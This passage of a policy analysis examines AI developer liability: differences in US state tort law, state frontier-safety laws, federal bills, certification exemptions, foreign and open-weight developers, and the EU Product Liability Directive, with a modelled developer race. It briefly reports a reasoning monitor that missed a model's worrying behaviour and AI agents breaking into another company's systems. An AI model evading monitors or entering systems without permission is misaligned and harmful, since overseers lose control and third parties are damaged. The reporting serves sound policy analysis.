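Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if near misses are unlikely and that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do less to prevent catastrophes, but he sees no strong reason to expect either problem. Anthropic's tests of new monitors that read a model's written reasoning give some cause for concern. The monitors caught the other cases Anthropic examined but would have missed the one it considers most worrying, which involved Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet the model was using as simulated.

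Punitive damages would also make it riskier for a developer to look for near misses. Anthropic searched its own records and published the Mythos 5 transcript, which a plaintiff could use to argue for a large award. A developer that never searched would have no such transcript to hand over. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and he doesn't think courts can solve this by changing liability law. He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to make sure developers investigate.

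## Whether the law reaches every competitor, at home and abroad

The case for equal liability depends on one rule covering every developer in the country. No American legislature has passed such a rule. Victims of an AI accident must rely mainly on ordinary tort law, which applies to developers of every size but differs from state to state.

### One developer under fifty sets of tort law

Suppose an AI agent that manages prescriptions gives patients the wrong doses in California and Virginia. A patient in California could argue that the agent was a defective product and, if the court accepted that software is a product, wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Virginia doesn't recognise strict product liability, so a patient there would have to show negligence or breach of warranty. A patient who was also careless, even slightly, would recover nothing for negligence in Virginia but would get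 a smaller award in California. Virginia also caps punitive damages at $350,000.

Courts usually apply the law of the state where the injury happened, unless another state has a closer connection to the case. A developer can choose one state's law in its contracts with customers, but that choice doesn't bind people who aren't party to the contract. One faulty update could therefore lead to lawsuits under the laws of dozens of states.

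A developer normally releases the same model everywhere, so it weighs its expected damages across all states. If an accident does $200 million of harm, half of it in states with strict liability and half in states with negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes $100 million. It therefore has half the incentive that a national strict rule would give it to go beyond reasonable care. So does any rival whose victims live in the same places. Differences between states weaken the rule for everyone, but they make it unequal only if one developer's victims are concentrated in more lenient states. That could happen to a start-up that sells to a few hospitals, but it's unlikely to matter much between two frontier developers.

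The requirements of existing law are also unclear. Frazier describes a suit by Megan Garcia against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let the case proceed on claims that included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, but the ruling didn't settle how careful a developer has to be. There are also few precedents on how to divide responsibility between the company that designed an AI agent and the business that used it, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026).

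Some lawsuits seek to restrict a company's conduct rather than make it pay for harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that an advocacy group sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

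### State laws for the largest developers

Three states have passed safety laws aimed at frontier developers.

| Law | In force | Developers with the main duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
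| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws impose duties, and fines for neglecting them, but they don't create a general liability for harm. A developer that publishes its framework and reports an accident on time has complied, however much damage the accident did. A late report can lead to a fine even if nobody was hurt.

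The fines are also small for the companies concerned. When Frazier wrote in June 2025, the pending New York bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of that size wouldn't make a frontier developer delay a release, but the laws could still help victims. A published framework shows what precautions a developer thought necessary, so a victim who can prove that the developer ignored them has a stronger negligence case.

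A draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would set similar duties nationally. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo outside audits, or face civil penalties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. The effect on liability would depend on whether the override covered ordinary tort claims as well as special AI laws. If it covered both and Congress put nothing in their place, all developers would be equally free of liability.

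### Proposals that would make developers pay

Rhode Island's S0358 would let people who were not using a model sue its developer if the model did something that would count as negligent or intentional wrongdoing by a human. Frazier considers this close to strict liability, because a developer could owe damages even after taking considerable care. If an AI agent emptied a stranger's bank account, the developer would have to pay just as a human thief would. But if the agent caused harm while acting as a careful person would have, the developer would owe nothing. Courts would presume that the model had the mental state the claim required unless the developer showed otherwise, so victims would not have to prove what an AI system intended.

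The Future of Life Institute's model bill applies strict liability only to catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and capable of such harm. Victims of an accident that caused $900 million in property damage and met none of the other thresholds would still have to rely on existing law.

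The bill sets the same standard for every covered developer, but their exposure would be unequal because some of the catastrophes it covers would cost more than the poorer developers could pay. The bill would also make all frontier developers in a model's chain of development jointly liable. If one developer built on another's model and couldn't pay its share of the damages, victims could collect that share from the richer developer.

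The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closer to a rule for every developer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product, with no minimum size. So a start-up that substantially altered another company's model would count as a developer. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists defective design, failure to warn, broken express warranties and strict liability as possible grounds for a claim. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue in federal court.

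The AI LEAD Act would still not make liability identical across the country. As Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes, it would override state law only where the two conflict. It would work more like a national minimum, above which state laws could still differ. In April 2026 the bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee with no vote scheduled, according to ModernAction's *AI LEAD Act*.

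The break-ins by AI agents led to narrower proposals. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes their argument that civil and criminal liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks. Even if such a bill treated all developers alike, it would cost the most for those whose products act on other computer systems.

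A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Two other drafts would create a duty of care, which is closer to negligence. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says Senate negotiators want to combine this duty with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would require developers and the businesses that deploy AI to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state rules but let states adopt stronger protections. *Proposed Senate Bill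 Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) says this may leave considerable room for state law, despite the draft's stated goal of one federal rulebook.

| Proposal | Standard | Who could be liable | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island S0358 | Liability for what would be a wrong if a human did it | Developers of covered models | State Senate committee, June 2025 |
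| Future of Life Institute bill | Strict liability for catastrophes | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Model text, July 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability | Developers of any size, and some deployers | US Senate committee, April 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking | Developers and operators of AI agents | Introduced, October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits by outsiders | AI developers | Draft, October 2026 |
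| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care | AI companies | Draft, September 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act | Duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Developers and deployers | Draft, March 2026 |

Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by early December 2026, and those still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing new bills on testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). These bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

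### Exemptions that only some developers can use

Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed, covers roughly the same models and scale of catastrophe as the Future of Life Institute's proposal. The institute's bill would make a developer liable for such a catastrophe however careful it had been, whereas SB 3444 would generally exempt a developer that had published its safety reports. Because the exemption covers only the largest models, a smaller developer that caused the same disaster would remain liable under ordinary law.

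Dean Ball proposes using certification to protect developers that follow good practice. Government-licensed private bodies would set safety standards and audit developers each year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards would not be liable when customers misused its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would still be liable if a model escaped during testing and harmed outsiders. Frazier describes a similar proposal in California, SB 813, which would shield developers that comply with third-party standards.

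An exemption can be open to every developer and still favour large ones. Suppose certification exempts a developer from liability for misuse and costs $20 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue expects to pay $200 million a year in damages, and one with $100 million in revenue expects to pay $2 million, which is 2 percent of revenue in both cases. The large developer gets certified and cuts its cost to 0.2 percent of revenue. The small one stays liable, because certification would cost ten times what it saved.

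The RISE Act, a federal bill, would protect developers from some claims when doctors, lawyers or other professionals make errors using their AI products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its product works, which is easier for a small developer than paying for annual audits. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the protection would not cover fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside the professional's work.

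In the two-developer model, an exemption's effect depends on who gets it and what they must do in return. The table uses the original numbers, including A's six-month lead and $500 billion in damages.

| Who is exempt | Required safety work | A's final lead | A's final risk | B's final risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 6 months | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Both | None | 6 months | 10% | 10% |
| Only A | None | 22 months | 10% | 2.0% |
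| Both | 9 months | 6 months | 4.1% | 4.1% |

If only A can afford a certificate that requires no real safety work, its chance of winning rises from 61 to 84 percent, because B still delays to avoid paying damages. A demanding certificate that both can obtain preserves the developers' order and makes both systems nearly as safe as full liability would. But a certified developer has no further reason to prevent the harms that the exemption covers, even if it discovers a cheap precaution that the standard left out.

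### What the Treasury said about a federal waiver

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) quotes this request and the response from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September that the government shouldn't give the companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He urged members of both chambers not to consider one, and said the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate".

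He repeated the point on television six days later, saying that the government would not take over responsibility from the labs and that they could slow down whenever they wanted (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

Bessent and Amodei seem to have been talking about different waivers. A waiver for conversations between competitors would mainly concern antitrust law, which restricts agreements between them, and wouldn't reduce what a developer owed to accident victims. It could even help developers delay together, which is also the aim of equal liability. Bessent's description fits SB 3444 better, since that bill would have limited damages.

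The law professor Zephyr Teachout opposes both kinds. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that developers can share safety information without an antitrust exemption, and that a cartel would escape the usual pressure of liability. She also wants state attorneys general and private victims to keep their power to sue, so that companies can't avoid enforcement by winning over the federal government. Her argument is a reason to accept some of the differences between states that Frazier wants Congress to remove.

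Bessent's testimony doesn't change the law. The Treasury can't waive state tort claims, and speaking against waivers doesn't give victims a new claim. Eastland reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules, but that legal experts doubt it is strong enough. Without new legislation, developers will remain liable, but on terms that courts have yet to work out.

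### Suing a developer in another country

A victim who wants damages from a foreign developer needs a court with power over the company and a way to collect the money. American courts generally have that power if the company deliberately did business in the court's state and the claim arises from that business. A Chinese developer that sells chatbot subscriptions to Californians could probably be sued there.

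Suing a foreign company is harder if its link to the state is indirect. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey injured his hand in a British-made machine. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't sue the manufacturer in New Jersey, even though it had sold its machines in the United States through a distributor. A federal claim can make such suits easier, because federal courts can sometimes count a foreign company's business in the whole country when no single state has enough of it. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal claim and require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits.

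A plaintiff who wins in an American court may still be unable to collect from a foreign developer. The court can seize the developer's property in the United States, but it needs a foreign court's help to reach property abroad. The United States has no treaty with China on enforcing judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments, including a California one that a Wuhan court enforced in 2017, so collection there is possible but uncertain.

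American courts can gain some leverage over a foreign company by restricting its access to the American market. Chinese drywall gave off gases that damaged thousands of American homes in the 2000s, and one manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, failed to pay a judgment or appear in court. In 2014 a federal judge held it in contempt and barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. Taishan settled many of the claims for $248 million in 2019. A Chinese AI developer with many paying customers in the United States might also prefer to pay, but one with few American customers would lose little by giving up the American market.

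A foreign developer whose assets are out of the courts' reach, in Beijing for example, has incentives similar to those of a judgment-proof developer, which is too poor to pay full damages. Both pay less than their rivals would for the same harm, and the reason they pay less doesn't change the effect on who leads.

Openly released weights are harder still to deal with, because a foreign developer can post them on a public website without selling anything in the United States or signing a contract with anyone there. An American who downloads the model and builds a product on it may be the only defendant a victim can reach. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving its open weights for five years after release, but it exempts the businesses that deploy the model. If a court couldn't reach the foreign developer, victims might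 have no one to sue under that bill, though they could still sue the business for negligence.

The AI LEAD Act handles unreachable foreign developers better. According to Barnes & Thornburg's article on the Act, a deployer can ask a court to dismiss the claim against it only if the developer is available and solvent. A business that used a model from an unreachable foreign developer would therefore risk having to pay for any harm the model caused. That risk would make the foreign model less attractive and remove some of the advantage its developer gains by avoiding liability.

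### Whether domestic liability hands the lead to China

Liu reports that senators at a September Senate hearing disagreed about whether slowing down American AI would give China the lead. The concern is easy to reproduce in the model. Suppose two American developers are three months apart, and a foreign developer is three months behind the second. All three systems are equally risky, and any developer that a court can reach would owe $500 billion for an accident. The other numbers are as before. The table shows each developer's chance of winning and when it releases its system, counted from when the leader would have released without liability.

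| Developer | Nobody liable | Only the Americans liable | All three liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American | Month 0, 41% | Month 11, 32% | Month 10, 45% |
| Second American | Month 3, 33% | Month 17, 21% | Month 14, 33% |
| Foreign | Month 6, 26% | Month 6, 47% | Month 20, 22% |

If only the American developers are liable, they stay in the same order relative to each other, but the foreign developer moves from last place to first. The public still gets some benefit, because the three systems' chances of causing an accident add up to about 16 percent, down from 30 percent without liability. If all three developers were liable, the total would be below 10 percent.

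However, the result depends on how much the Americans would have to pay. In the version with one American and one foreign developer, an American developer with a six-month lead stays ahead as long as the damages are below about $342 billion. At just under that amount, it waits almost six months, and its system's risk falls from 10 to about 5.5 percent. A country that is ahead can use part of its lead to make its systems safer, but the shorter the lead, the less liability it can impose without falling behind a country that imposes none.

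In December 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. That is roughly the gap in these examples, so liability for very large catastrophes could plausibly change which country leads, while liability for damages of a few billion dollars would be far too small to do so. The effect on national power is also uncertain, because public release dates may be weak evidence of which country has the best models in its laboratories or uses them most widely.

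The model also assumes that the foreign developer's progress doesn't depend on American developers. Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reports Bessent's testimony that Chinese firms distil American models, which means they train their own models on the stronger models' answers. To the extent that a Chinese developer relies on distillation, a later American release delays the Chinese model too. The developer could catch up this way, but it would struggle to pull ahead.

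Bessent wants to answer Chinese competition with more American open-source models, which could conflict with his support for liability. A rule like the Future of Life Institute's would give American companies a reason to keep their models closed, while Chinese companies beyond the reach of American courts could continue to release theirs openly.

China's Civil Code imposes liability for defective products and for harm caused by highly dangerous activities. A Chinese developer might therefore have to pay for an accident in Shanghai, even if a victim in Chicago could never collect. The Code doesn't show how Chinese courts would treat a frontier AI company, particularly one the government considered important to national strategy.

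Weil proposes a treaty under which countries would enforce one another's judgments for AI harm. If an American court ordered a Chinese developer to pay, Chinese courts would help collect the money, and American courts would do the same for Chinese victims. In the model, this would move the developers from the middle column of the table towards the last one.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which requires its members to enforce many of one another's civil judgments, is a partial precedent. The United States has signed it but not ratified it, and China has not joined. The convention also lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, which Weil wants to use against developers that risk uninsurable catastrophes. A treaty on AI would have to go further, and each government would have to accept large foreign judgments against companies it regards as strategic assets. Both governments might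 still want a treaty, since without one each country could suffer accidents for which the other's developers never pay.

### The European Union's rule for importers

The European Union deals with foreign developers by making someone inside its borders liable as well. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. Manufacturers of any size are liable for defective products, even without proof of carelessness. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe.

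This treats American, Chinese and European developers more equally in Europe than any American proposal does in the United States. An importer that might have to pay for a Chinese model's defects can demand a lower price, a promise of reimbursement or evidence of safety testing. The Directive only covers harm to individuals, such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and lost data. If an AI agent wrecked a company's systems, the company would need to bring some other claim.

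The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a developer's carelessness caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on the law of each member state, much as they depend on state law in the United States.

The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells in Europe is liable for defects in the whole product. A business that used free Chinese model weights in a medical device, for example, would have to pay for injuries the weights caused, even if nobody could sue the developer.
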